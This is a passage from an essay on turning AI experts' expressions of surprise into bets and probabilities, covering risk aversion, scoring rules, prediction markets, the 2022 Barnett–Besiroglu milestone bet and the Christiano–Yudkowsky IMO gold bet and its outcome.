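People who bet against each other have to agree on what they are betting on. Staël von Holstein and Matheson test a definition by imagining a clairvoyant who can see the future. If the clairvoyant would have to ask a question before giving the outcome, the definition isn't finished. The software project has resolution criteria, but the clairvoyant would still have to ask, for example, whether the model may try several times and submit its best attempt.

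Loose terms also distort the price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* records the objection that a ticket's price measures the probability that the event happens and the prize is paid. Suppose the expert thinks success has a 20% chance, but that the judges would have only a 70% chance of recognising it if it happened. The ticket is then worth 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 cents to her, which understates her 20% credence in success.

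A date matters because people tend to neglect time. According to the manual, they may give similar probabilities to a war starting within a month and within a year. An interviewer who suspects this can ask the expert to price bets with several deadlines and check whether the prices rise as the deadlines get later. A public record of the bets lets other people check the result and, after enough bets, the expert's calibration.

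An interviewer could also attach written terms, a date and a public record to a question about what would surprise an expert. Yudkowsky's question to the panel had a date. But people who bet have a stronger reason to insist on these, since vague terms can cost them money.

How surprised an expert is by a result can show that her numbers were wrong. Staël von Holstein and Matheson noticed that when a result fell outside the range an expert had given, the expert was sometimes less surprised than that range implied. Experts had left out events such as strikes, price controls and wars because they didn't think it was their job to allow for them. An AI expert might likewise say 20% while assuming that nothing will interrupt the supply of chips. If a chip shortage delays the project past the deadline, a ticket pays nothing unless the terms cancel the bet, so she should ask herself whether such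 a shortage would surprise her before she names a price.

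## Why the odds people accept can differ from what they believe

An expert who gives a model a 20% chance of finishing the four-week software project should value a ticket that pays $1 if it succeeds at 20 cents. But she might have good reasons to name 11 cents, or 33, without changing her view of AI. Her price matches her probability only if a dollar is worth as much to her after a success as after a failure, the stake is small, the other side knows nothing that she doesn't, payment is certain and prompt, and she can't affect the result. Bets on AI often break several of these conditions at once.

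### Large stakes

Suppose the expert has savings of $50,000, and the ticket pays $50,000 instead of $1. She dislikes risk so much that halving her savings would hurt her as much as doubling them would please her. If her credence is exactly 20%, she would pay at most about 14 cents per dollar of prize to buy a ticket, and would want at least 32 cents per dollar to sell one. Someone who saw only these two prices might conclude that she had no exact credence.

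If the ticket paid $100, both prices would be within 0.02 cents of 20 cents. Small stakes nearly remove the distortion, but they also give her less reason to think hard.

Risk aversion affects scoring rules too. Suppose an interviewer pays an expert $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty. If the expert honestly reports 20%, she earns $96 if the model fails and $36 if it succeeds, or $84 on average. Reporting 50% earns her $75 either way, which she might prefer if she is cautious. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* cites Winkler and Murphy's 1970 finding that risk-averse forecasters can shift their reports toward equal probabilities, while risk-seeking forecasters shift theirs toward the extremes.

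### Other stakes in the outcome

Even when stakes are small, the odds an expert accepts can differ from what she believes if a dollar is worth more to her in one outcome than in the other. A programmer who expects to lose her job if models can finish four-week projects would need the money most when the ticket pays, so she might buy it as insurance for more than 20 cents. An employee with shares in the AI company would be rich if the models succeeded, so she would rather have extra money if they failed.

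Write *k* for the value to her of an extra dollar if the model succeeds, divided by its value if the model fails. For a small ticket, the price *q* at which she is indifferent satisfies

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If both have a credence of 20%, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1/4. The programmer's price is then 33 cents if her *k* is 2, and the shareholder's is 11 cents if her *k* is 1/2. An interviewer who hears "33 cents" can't tell whether the person has a credence of 33%, or has a credence of 20% and is worried about her job.

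*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) reprints a 1988 analysis by Kadane and Robert Winkler of three ways to elicit a probability. These are lotteries (such as the wheel), scoring rules, and promissory notes, which work like the ticket. All three recover the expert's credence if each extra dollar is always worth the same to her. If it isn't, the lottery still works as long as she has no other stake in the event, which Kadane and Winkler call the no-stakes condition. Scoring rules and promissory notes then need both that condition and payments close to zero.

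Even the wheel can give the wrong probability when the expert has other stakes in the outcome. The programmer is choosing between $100 that she would get only if she lost her job and $100 that she might get whether she lost it or not. She would be indifferent between them when 33% of the wheel was orange, the same wrong answer that the ticket gives.

The most extreme cases are outcomes after which money would be useless. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, and a 60% chance that money will no longer matter to her if it does. Her *k* is 0.4, so she would pay at most 29 cents for a ticket on AGI. She would accept an even-money bet only if her credence were above 71%.

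### Long waits

Two bettors who don't trust each other to pay may both put their stakes in a neutral account. If the account pays no interest and they could earn 7% a year elsewhere, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth about 51 cents today. Someone who was 90% sure of an event would therefore pay at most 46 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar in ten years if the event happens.

The other side also has money tied up and wants compensation. At a 7% annual return, the two sides can agree on odds for a ten-year bet only if their credences differ by at least 97 percentage points (1.07¹⁰ − 1 = 0.97). Long bets with locked stakes therefore attract only people who disagree almost completely or who don't mind losing money. Over two years, a difference of 14 points is enough.

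If nobody puts up money until the end, the lost interest disappears, but each side has to trust the other to pay.

### Insiders

Suppose a stranger offers the expert 30 cents for a ticket that she values at 20. The stranger might work for the developer and have already seen the model finish such a project. Suppose also that half the people who might make this offer know the outcome and will buy only if the model succeeds, while the other half know no more than she does and would buy either way. In 100 such situations, the model succeeds in 20, and she gets an offer in all 20. It fails in 80, and she gets an offer in 40 of those. So when she gets an offer, the chance of success is 20 in 60, or 33%, and selling at 30 cents would lose her 3 cents on average. She should refuse, even though her credence was 20% before the offer.

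Experts who work on the system themselves can also change the outcome. An engineer might think her team's model has a 20% chance of success if everyone works normal hours, and a 35% chance if she persuades them to work weekends. If she buys a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if the model succeeds, she is counting on the weekend work. Anyone who reads her price as a forecast needs to know which plan she had in mind, and whether she would have chosen it without the bet. A $1 payout is unlikely to make her push for weekend work, but a $50,000 payout could.

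### An experiment on paying for honesty

Economists can counter the effect of risk aversion by paying forecasters in lottery tickets instead of money. The score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, so the $96 and $36 that the expert would have earned for an honest 20% become chances of 96% and 36%. As with the wheel, her feelings about risk then shouldn't matter, and reporting her true belief gives her the best overall chance of winning.

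In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people respond to this rule as the theory predicts. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance, such as eight in ten, that a red urn had been randomly picked instead of a blue one. The students then had to report that chance, which was shown on their screen. They were told that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning an $8 prize.

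One group saw exactly how each possible report would change their chances, and 41.5% of its reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% in a group of 60 students who did not see these figures. When the true chance was not 50%, more than half of the first group's wrong reports had moved toward 50%. Another group learned about the payoffs only from feedback after each round, and its error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

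The rule penalizes such errors only slightly. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. If the less likely urn turns up, the lower report raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51%. Several students wrote that they had stayed near 50% to be safe.

This could matter a great deal for unlikely AI events. An expert who believes the chance is 1% but reports 11% lowers her chance of winning a $1,000 prize by one percentage point, which costs her $10 on average. But if a company uses a 5% threshold to decide whether to take a $1 million precaution, her report would lead it to spend the money when it shouldn't. The experiment used no chances below 20%, so it doesn't show how strong the pull would be at 1%.

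In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed a wider set of experiments and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. They also cite studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, so their conclusion doesn't justify dropping payment. It seems sensible to pay AI experts by a proper scoring rule, tell them that honesty serves them best, and give the formula only to those who ask. Only one of the 60 students who hadn't seen the figures asked for them. AI researchers would probably ask more often, and many already know the formula.

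### Markets, polls and play money

If bets distort beliefs in so many ways, asking people for probabilities might work better. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, tested this on world events. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports results for 261 events and more than 2,400 people. The researchers randomly assigned people either to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities and receive Brier scores.

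Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, forecasts from teams of up to 15 people were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the results. The teams' advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time.

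The timing is encouraging for AI, where many questions take a long time to resolve, although long questions in the tournament generally lasted months. The weighting is a problem because a panel of AI experts whose forecasts nobody has scored has no track records to base weights on. Its organiser would have to use something like the simple average, which did worse than the market.

A person can offer a price that doesn't match the probability they state at the same moment. In the tournament's third year, 535 people in a market had to state a probability before each order. Their prices and stated probabilities had a correlation of 0.66. About 16% of orders would have lost money on average if the trader's stated probability were right, and such orders were more common when traders were selling off an earlier position.

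On 113 questions, the market's average Brier score was 0.227, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. The simple average of the stated probabilities scored 0.283, and a weighted and adjusted average scored 0.210. The adjusted average's lead over the market could be due to chance, but combining it with the market price was reliably better than using the price alone. An interviewer with time for two questions should therefore probably ask an AI expert for both a price and a probability. However, these traders were not risking their own money, and those who were active enough received a $250 gift card regardless of what they earned in the market.

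Real money may improve forecasts less than economists tend to assume. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared two betting sites on 208 American football games in 2003. On the real-money site, TradeSports, the average price of the favourites implied a 65.1% chance of winning, and they won 65.9% of their games. On the play-money site, NewsFutures, the figures were 65.6% and 66.8%. The average errors were almost identical (0.439 and 0.436).

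Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives the rich more influence, whereas play-money traders can only become rich by predicting well. NewsFutures let its richest players bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, so a modest prize might be enough for AI experts as well. But football fans have plenty of free statistics and learn the result the same day. An AI expert might have to spend a week testing a model before giving a good answer, and bragging rights may not be enough to motivate that much work.

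Choosing the right forecasters appears to matter more than the method used to collect their forecasts. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the tournament's superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season, with crowds about three times as large. The superforecasters were more accurate in both markets and team polls, and the two methods were statistically tied. A budget for AI forecasts might be better spent on scoring many experts over several years than on larger stakes for a few.

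### A bet on seven milestones

Public bets on AI don't have the controls of these experiments. One of the best documented began in April 2022 on the forum LessWrong, after a post gave a probability of more than 30% that AI was three to seven years from becoming extremely dangerous. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these things would happen by a deadline:

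- A model scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
- A developer trains a single model using more than 10³⁰ computing operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
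- A model wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot reliably does the dishes and puts them away, at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The terms for the robot specified many details that the panellist who named the dishwasher had left out. The robot had to have an error rate below 1% and take less than 120% of a person's average time. A video had to report how often the robot malfunctioned, so Figure's 2026 demonstration would not have counted.

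Takers could bet at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or risk three times what they could win with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Tomás B. took the even bet, with $500 staked on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the longer bet, risking $1,500 to win $500. If the bets are taken at face value, Tomás B. thought the chance of two or more milestones being met by the 2026 deadline was at least 50%, and Helm-Burger thought the chance by the 2030 deadline was at least 75%.

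Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to profit from the longer bet. When they accepted it, Barnett said he expected to lose. A reader who saw only that he was betting against short timelines would have misunderstood his view of the milestones.

A jump in scores on MATH soon changed his mind further. He downloaded the problems, found that many were routine, and put his chances at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the break-even point for each. He conceded in March 2023, though he didn't think he had lost yet. For example, the new model GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% on every subject. Besiroglu conceded that December. Both paid, and one of the winners promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research.

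Barnett later thought that nearly all the predictions had been poor. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, the computing milestone would have been met by continuing the existing trend, and he had not known how far human drivers usually go without a major mistake. He still thought they had been right about the robot. Some of the numbers the bet produced were therefore credences about tests he had not yet looked at closely.

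An insider could also have had an advantage in the bet. A commenter noted that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 by August 2022 and spent months evaluating it before the release. During those months, its staff knew more about several of the milestones than the people offering the bet did.

### Money in advance

Several commenters objected that winnings would be worthless after a catastrophe. One solution is for the person who doubts the catastrophe to pay at the start. The economist Bryan Caplan did this in a bet with Yudkowsky, who has to pay him if the world doesn't end before 2030.

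Paying one side up front turns the bet into a loan, so whether people accept it can also depend on their other uses for the money and on their borrowing terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet with a deadline at the end of 2027. In the discussion, one commenter advised donating $X to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, instead of locking up $2X to get the group $X now. Another person in the discussion could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% a year.

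Suppose someone receives €10,000 in June 2024 and must repay €20,000 in early 2028 if humanity survives. Ignoring other uses of money, this is a good deal if her credence in extinction is above 50%. But if she can borrow €10,000 at 10% a year, the loan is better whatever her credence, because she would owe only about €14,000 and wouldn't have to repay that after extinction either. Accepting the bet therefore also shows that she can't borrow cheaply or has another reason to bet. Colbourn apparently had another reason, since he would have preferred a deadline five years away but made an exception so that the first bet of its kind would happen.

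### What a refusal shows

In January 2025 the same skeptic of short timelines offered another bet, for $10,000 at even odds. He would pay if a question about superintelligent AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus resolved clearly by the end of 2028, and would collect in January 2029 if it didn't. He had unsuccessfully proposed similar bets to some prominent people who worry about AI, and thought the most likely reason they didn't accept was that they did not really believe in short timelines.

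Critics of the offer had other explanations. Someone who expects superintelligence to go badly might not live to collect. If she thinks she has an 80% chance of receiving the money after winning, but is sure to pay after losing, she needs a credence above 56% to accept an even bet. The offerer replied that they could agree on a later deadline. If she thought superintelligence was 60% likely by then, she would gain 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08 of the stake on average, or $800. This answers the objection, except for someone who thinks she has almost no chance of being paid. Another critic found that the Metaculus question depended on a vague definition of weaker AGI, so it might never resolve clearly.

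People drew similar conclusions from the small number of takers in 2022. One commenter wondered if what people said about timelines differed from what they believed. But the post that started the argument had claimed only a probability above 30%, and anyone who put the probability of two milestones by 2030 below 75% should have refused the longer bet. Even someone certain to win it would have gained only 33% in nearly eight years. If the stake had to be held without interest, investing the same money at 7% a year would have earned about twice as much. The even bet had better odds, but its deadline was less than four years away, near the start of the period the post had warned about.

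Some people who refuse to bet may already have risked more than money on their beliefs. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, which implies a credence of at least 91%. But the bettor could not afford a large bet, and he chose these odds partly to make a small one interesting. He had left a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety, which is good evidence that he takes short timelines seriously, though we can't infer a probability from it.

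An interviewer learns more from a refusal if it leads to a counter-offer. If an expert turns down an even bet on AGI by 2030 but would take it with payment in advance, she was probably worried about collecting the money. If she would take it with a deadline of 2032, she probably objected to the date. If she refuses every version that seems to answer her objections, there is more reason to doubt that she believes what she says.

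### Remedies

No single remedy deals with everything. The table shows which distortions each of four common ones removes.

| Distortion | Small stakes | Scoring rule paid in lottery tickets | Reputation stakes | Early milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Mostly | In theory | No | No |
| Other stakes in the outcome | No | No | No | Partly |
| Money locked up for years | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
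| A better-informed opponent | No | Yes | Only if there is no opponent | No |
| Doubt about payment | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Influence over the result | Mostly | Only if the prize is small | No | No |

Lowering the stakes doesn't solve the problem of locked-up money, because the lost interest shrinks in proportion to the prize. A scoring rule solves it because the interviewer provides the prize and the expert stakes nothing. The expert also doesn't have to worry about betting against someone better informed, since the interviewer doesn't choose which side to take.

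Reputation stakes require no money, and the football results suggest that status and small prizes can motivate people well enough. But if only the closest forecast on a single question earns credit, an expert who believes the probability is 20% may be tempted to say 5%. A reputation built on many scored forecasts gives her less reason to do this. Public bets can provide a record, but few people make them. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* describes a registry of long-term bets that opened in 2002 and never became very popular. The registry allows only even odds, so a bet there shows only whether each side's credence is above or below 50%.

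Milestones help because people can settle bets on them within a few years, while money still matters. Two weeks before the 2022 offer, Tamay (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, had proposed a way to bet on long-term questions without waiting for the answer, and he and Barnett offered takers a version of it as a series of two-year contracts. This reduces the problem of waiting, but a milestone is still a different event from the one people care about. Barnett lost on his milestones and moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025. He also moved his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047, still 22 years after his date for the exams.

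## One AI disagreement taken from surprise to odds

Unlike Barnett and Besiroglu, who offered odds from the start, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky first talked about being "surprised" and later gave odds, in a public written exchange in November 2021. Their comments show what each man meant by "surprised" and why the odds changed.

Christiano expected fairly smooth progress in AI, with AI doing a lot for the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought the change could come abruptly, with few economic signs beforehand. They looked for an event in the next few years on which their views differed, and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

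### From "not surprised" to 8%

Yudkowsky thought automated theorem proving had a lot of untapped potential. He wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by a run of shocking headlines in 2023, followed by an AI winning IMO gold in 2024. Christiano replied that gold in 2024 would surprise him at "something like the 1% level", or perhaps more than that. He asked for "some kind of quantitative measure of how not-surprised you are", because if Yudkowsky only meant 2%, they should probably argue about something else.

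Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky's remark and added that Metaculus forecasters gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was at least 16%. He had doubled the Metaculus forecast, which looked too low to him, and said he would have to look into it before saying how far above 16% he was.

Christiano revised his forecasts several times. He raised his 1% for 2024 to about 2% after more thought, and gave under 4% for the end of 2025. Then he studied ten years of past papers and settled on 8% for gold and a separate 4% for solving the hardest problem. He restated these forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022 and added a rough 20% for silver or bronze.

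| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Answer | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Gold | 2024 | "would not be surprised at all" | |
| Christiano | Gold | 2024 | About 1% | |
| Yudkowsky | An AI able to win gold exists | End of 2025 | At least 16% | Date, and a number for words |
| Christiano | Gold | 2024 | About 2% | His mind |
| Christiano | Gold | End of 2025 | Under 4% | Date |
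| Christiano | Gold, by an AI built before the contest | 2025 contest (July) | 8% | His mind, and the date |
| Christiano | Hardest problem, same condition | 2025 contest | 4% | Event |
| Christiano | Silver or bronze | 2025 contest | About 20% | Event |

Christiano changed his mind about gold only twice. Going from 2% to just under 4% needed no new opinion, because the later deadline gave AI another year and another contest. The step from 4% to 8% is larger than it looks, because the deadline had moved up from December to July. Before the 2025 contest, he commented on the play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he thought he would have said 10% if an AI could have attempted the 2025 problems at any time until the end of that year. The past papers had therefore raised his estimate for roughly the same event from under 4% to about 10%.

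### What the words had hidden

Christiano wrote that he was "not surprised by silver or bronze", which he gave about a 20% chance. Yudkowsky's 16% was for the end of 2025, so he presumably thought the same result was less likely in 2024, yet he would not have been surprised "at all" by it then. Both men said they would not be surprised by things they thought would probably not happen.

Christiano gave 92% to no gold and Yudkowsky gave about 84%, so both thought gold unlikely. Someone who heard only that gold would surprise Christiano and wouldn't surprise Yudkowsky might have thought Yudkowsky expected it.

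They may even have had the same surprise threshold. Christiano thought he would have "the right to be surprised" by a gold medal at 8%, and he wasn't surprised by lesser medals at 20%, so his threshold was between the two. If Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" meant roughly 16%, his threshold was no higher than that. A threshold of 10% would fit both men, and it would be far below the 40% or 50% at which the European doctors switched their answers. A reader who applied the doctors' threshold to Yudkowsky's remark would have attributed a much higher forecast to him than the one he gave.

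### What the terms brought out

To give odds on an AI winning gold at the IMO, Christiano had to know how many problems gold requires. He had been at the IMO in 2008 and thought, from memory, that it usually took five out of six. When he looked at recent contests, he found many years in which four were enough.

He then went through the papers from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and within reach in 2011 and 2015. An AI would also get several attempts, since any contest up to 2025 would count. He concluded that the task was much easier than he had expected and that he deserved to lose some points for his 4% estimate.

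In the meantime, Christiano had learned something about an exam, but AI had not advanced. He later called his first answers a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He also suspected that wanting to stay consistent with those answers had made his final figure lower. People get attached to the numbers they give, which is a drawback of asking for them early.

The two men had taken their event from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins gold. Its rules required the developer to release the AI openly before the contest began. Yudkowsky dropped this condition because a company might have the ability and keep it private. A commenter suspected that most Metaculus forecasters had never noticed the condition. If so, it is unclear whether the 8% probability that Yudkowsky doubled was for the event with or without it.

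The "hardest problem" also needed a definition. Christiano chose problem 6, the last of the second day, unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case he would use problem 3 instead. He was trying to avoid problems that are hard for people but that a computer can solve mechanically. Readers who knew the contest well still disagreed about whether solving the hardest problem was more likely than winning gold. One would have given the hardest problem a higher probability. Another, a former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought gold was much more likely, because a program built for routine problem types could earn most of the points.

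Christiano noticed an inconsistency in his estimate. He thought there might be a 10% chance that one of the four contests would have a certain kind of inequality as its hardest problem, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Those two figures alone give 5%, more than his 4% for the whole claim. He kept the 4% and said he would accept the blame if he lost because of such a problem.

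By 2025 Christiano's terms for the market filled a long comment. The AI had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, with no partial credit. A company couldn't run a hundred systems and report only the one that won. If a company didn't disclose the running time, and its design seemed to benefit from enormous amounts of computing, he would assume the AI had taken too long. The terms were needed because traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had already argued over whether a new model could settle the bet with the 2024 problems.

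### How far ahead "not yet" can be trusted

Yudkowsky wanted more than a probability, so he also asked Christiano how far his "Nope Vision" extended, meaning how many years ahead he could reliably say that something would not happen. In particular, he asked whether Christiano would start saying "for all I know, this could happen within four years" before the event was less than four years away.

The question was aimed at sceptics who say "not in the next five years" every year. They are usually right, since any given feat arrives in only one year. Suppose a feat arrives after exactly 20 years and a sceptic says "not within four years" at the start of each year. The sceptic is right 16 times out of 20 without ever warning that the feat is close. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could predict more than about two years ahead except in the easiest cases, and cited the panellist whose prediction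 about pronoun puzzles had held by only months.

Christiano replied that how far ahead he could predict depended on how long and robust a trend he had to extrapolate, and theorem proving had hardly any. Few people had invested in it, so there were probably easy gains left. He expected to become less confident as AI systems got closer to gold. If spending rose from $1 million to $1 billion and the systems still weren't close, he might become much more confident, because further progress would be easier to predict.

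That is a sensible answer, and it gives an interviewer something to check later. But Christiano's first reaction did badly on Yudkowsky's test. He recalled initially thinking that gold was "significantly more than 5 years away", and it was less than four years away. His 8% estimate did better because, though low, it did not rule the event out.

An expert's answer of "not yet" is therefore more informative if the interviewer repeats the question every year and also asks what would change the expert's mind. Even a hundred correct answers of "not yet" are weak evidence of foresight unless the expert begins to doubt that answer before AI achieves the feat.

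### Whether a worldview owes anyone a bet

The IMO forecast grew out of a longer argument about how suddenly AI might become powerful. Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, discussed the question in a September 2021 dialogue. Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying things like "people like Paul get surprised by reality". He thought this was nonsense and offered to bet on whatever Yudkowsky liked.

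One of Yudkowsky's examples was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go. Christiano said that it was not much of a surprise on his view, and produced a chart of steady improvement in Go programs. He first estimated that DeepMind's later system was about five years ahead of the trend, then corrected this to ten and conceded that the difference was large. Yudkowsky worried that anyone can find a measure that makes an event seem predictable in hindsight. Christiano answered that his chart dated from 2014, before the event. Neither could produce a forecast of his own from that time, so they could not settle who should have been surprised.

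Christiano's demand was fair, because a critic who says a way of reasoning fails in practice should be able to name some future case where it will fail. He said it was also fine if the two of them agreed about everything observable and differed only about AGI, but then neither could claim that experience supported his side.

Yudkowsky hesitated to bet partly because each man thought his own view fitted the ordinary world. Both would consult the same trends before naming odds, so no bet would result. He also expected most individual benchmarks to stay on trend, partly because researchers aim at them, and thought the disagreement would show only across many of them. Finally, he doubted that anyone could foresee the path AI would take, arguing that nobody in 1900 could have predicted the Wright brothers' first aeroplane by studying trends in travel.

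One of Yudkowsky's defenders later argued that it is easier to predict from physics that people will one day send a probe to the Moon than to predict when, or what rockets will be like in five years. The defender added that Yudkowsky had been willing to bet against a whole portfolio of specific predictions if Christiano would write one. A critic objected that Christiano would then take all the risks, while Yudkowsky would judge him against a baseline that existed only in Yudkowsky's head.

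The defence is right that a destination can be easier to predict than the route. You can know that a marble dropped into a bowl will end up at the bottom without predicting a single bounce. But someone who makes no claim about the bounces can't take credit for them or accuse other people of being surprised by them. Yudkowsky softened the accusation during the dialogue, saying that Christiano's style of reasoning seemed to do badly at explaining the past when he tried it himself.

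People can still bet when the future is unpredictable. Someone who gives gold a 16% chance can bet on it at 9 to 1 against, which implies a 10% chance, and someone who gives it 8% can take the other side. Both expect to profit, and neither has to think gold is likely. Yudkowsky and Christiano made roughly this kind of bet, though they staked only their reputations.

Yudkowsky's proposal was close to an open surprise question. He and Christiano would each name events that would make them worry they were living in the other's world. Yudkowsky went first and said he would count it strongly in Christiano's favour if someone spent $10 trillion on training one model, or if fairly good programmers commonly earned $20 million a year. He suggested it would count in his own favour if a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before AI had visibly sped up the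 economy.

Christiano answered that there was a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year in world output. Yudkowsky asked whether that was his probability or an upper bound, and whether he would at least agree that such a proof fit Yudkowsky's view of the future better than his own. Christiano later said that he wouldn't find such a proof very surprising, so they never agreed that it would distinguish their views.

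In another exchange, the roles were reversed. Christiano volunteered that in a few years a single clever idea worth a fourfold improvement would be "very surprising" to him, and Yudkowsky asked how many years "a few" was and how big a jump would be shocking tomorrow. Christiano said he meant an idea that helped more than spending four times as much on computing. They tested this on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano estimated that it had been worth about a factor of 100 in English–German translation and 10 in English–French. Yudkowsky expected wins that big to continue and Christiano didn't, so they had found a real disagreement. Christiano expected that they would then argue about which measurements counted.

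### Gold, but not the hardest problem

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold. They had taken up to three days on some problems, and people had translated the questions into formal language for them. An AI gold in 2024 would not have surprised Yudkowsky "at all", but it didn't happen, and the result favored Christiano's estimate of 1% or 2% for that year.

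A year later, Google's and OpenAI's models each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Prediction market odds had implied that gold was unlikely that year. The IMO's graders certified Google's result, which Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. OpenAI said in its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, that the model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet.

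The Manifold market resolved to yes on 9 December, and a comment under Christiano's post notes that he confirmed the result.

His 4% claim had a different outcome. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, so under his rule it was the hardest problem, and neither model solved it. The 2024 result is harder to judge. *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024) reports that DeepMind's systems solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 6. Only five contestants had solved problem 6, and DeepMind called it the hardest. But Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* explains that problem 6 was algebra, and problem 3 was one of the two combinatorics problems that DeepMind's systems had failed to solve. Problem 3 was therefore the hardest under Christiano's rule.

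He had said in 2021 that he would rather pick the hardest problem after seeing the test, and had written a rule only because committing to a procedure seemed better. Under that rule, the event he thought 4% likely did not happen in either year. The result could otherwise have depended on whether three days was too long.

### One bit of credit

Christiano had proposed that they keep score in bits. An AI gold carried 3.6 bits of surprisal for him, at 8%, and 2.6 bits for Yudkowsky, at 16%. The credit is the difference between the two:

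- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about 1/8 of a bit.

The amounts are unequal because Christiano would have been right about something both men thought likely. One bit means that Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability Christiano did. An observer who had trusted them equally and knew nothing else about them should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano.

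Christiano first wrote that readers should do just that, then moved the remark to a footnote because neither man had thought very carefully about the question. One commenter would have shifted the weights by only 5%. That seems more reasonable to me than a factor of two, because one of the two forecasts was made by doubling somebody else's number.

Christiano limited his loss by checking the past papers and moving from 4% to 8%. If he had stayed at 4%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits from the gold. Without a gold, 4% would have earned Christiano only 0.06 bits more than 8%. Christiano also invited Yudkowsky to raise "at least 16%" to a firmer number so that he would get full credit if he was right, but Yudkowsky left it at 16%. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits from a gold and lost about 0.44 without one.

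Before the result, each man could expect to gain very little. Yudkowsky's expected gain by his own probabilities was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or 0.05 bits. Christiano's expected gain by his own probabilities was 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky would have needed about 20 independent bets like this one to expect to gain one bit. Christiano likewise said that such updates are slow and that a bigger portfolio would be better.

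### What the medal says about the theories

Christiano had also written down how a gold would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%. This would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he must have thought gold was twice as likely if such AI was coming by 2040 than if it wasn't. His probability of a very sudden takeoff in AI's abilities might rise from 30% to 50%. He planned a somewhat smaller change if AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

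He thought the bet mainly tested one of his intuitions about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had no real trend to extrapolate, so the result couldn't show whether extrapolating trends works. The field had also attracted little investment and mattered little to the economy, so it was a poor test of whether progress is smooth in areas where many people compete. The two men were even hopeful about similar theorem-proving methods.

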